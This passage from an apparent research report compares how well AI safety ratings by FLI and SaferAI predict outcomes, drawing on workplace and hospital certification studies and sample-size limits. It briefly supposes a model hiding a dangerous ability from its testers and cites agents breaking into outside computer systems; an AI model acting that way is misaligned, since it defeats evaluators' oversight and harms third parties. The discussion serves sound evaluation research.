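Together, these studies suggest some conditions under which a rating is more likely to predict outcomes. These conditions are only a rough guide, because nobody has tested them directly and the studies differ in many other ways.

| Condition | FLI | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors see how people work | Mostly no; they read public material and survey answers | No; they score written commitments |
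| The outcome is close to the rated practice | Yes for attacks on models, no for honesty | Perhaps for dangerous biology questions, no for everyday harms |
| The rating counts past results | Only in Current Harms | No |
| Assessors measure the same thing in the same way | Unclear; reviewers choose their own weights and their grades are confidential | Largely; it uses fixed criteria and publishes its reasons |

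The first condition isn't enough on its own, because hospital surveyors visit the wards, yet accreditation barely predicted deaths. The second fits the AI results best, since practice scores are much more closely linked to resistance to attack (0.92) than to honesty under pressure (0.36).

The modest effects in other industries also cast doubt on the 0.92 figure. If certificates and inspections change injury rates by between 0 and 20%, a nearly perfect link between AI companies' paperwork and their models' resistance to attack would be remarkable. Chance and model capability probably account for some of that link.

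### Limits of the comparison

The most obvious difference is the number of organisations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the usual level of significance, a study needs about

*n* = 3 + (2.8 / artanh *r*)²

organisations, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a function on most scientific calculators. That is 194 organisations for a correlation of 0.2 and 85 for 0.3. With ten companies, a study can reliably detect only a correlation of nearly 0.8. If AI ratings were as informative as a typical rating elsewhere, a comparison of ten companies would probably miss it.

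AI products also change much faster. The Danish researchers followed workplaces for three years after certification, and Johnson and colleagues measured injuries over five years. AI companies often replace their flagship models within months, so a practice may have little time to show an effect before the product changes. But testers can ask a model thousands of questions in a day, while a workplace may go years without a severe accident.

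The outcomes that matter most to SaferAI haven't happened. Older industries improved their practices gradually by learning from accidents, as Stelling and colleagues point out, but some harms from AI could be irreversible or global and leave no chance to learn. A model might also hide a dangerous ability from its testers, which a faulty machine can't do. So the borrowed criteria may have a good record in aviation but not in AI.

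Evidence about common harms may not carry over to catastrophes either. Even among workplaces, the American study found fewer injuries overall after certification, but the Danish one found no further fall in severe accidents. For AI, the closest substitute for data on catastrophes is data on near misses, such as agents breaking into outside computer systems. Researchers could compare ratings with near misses if every company had to look for them and report them in the same way.
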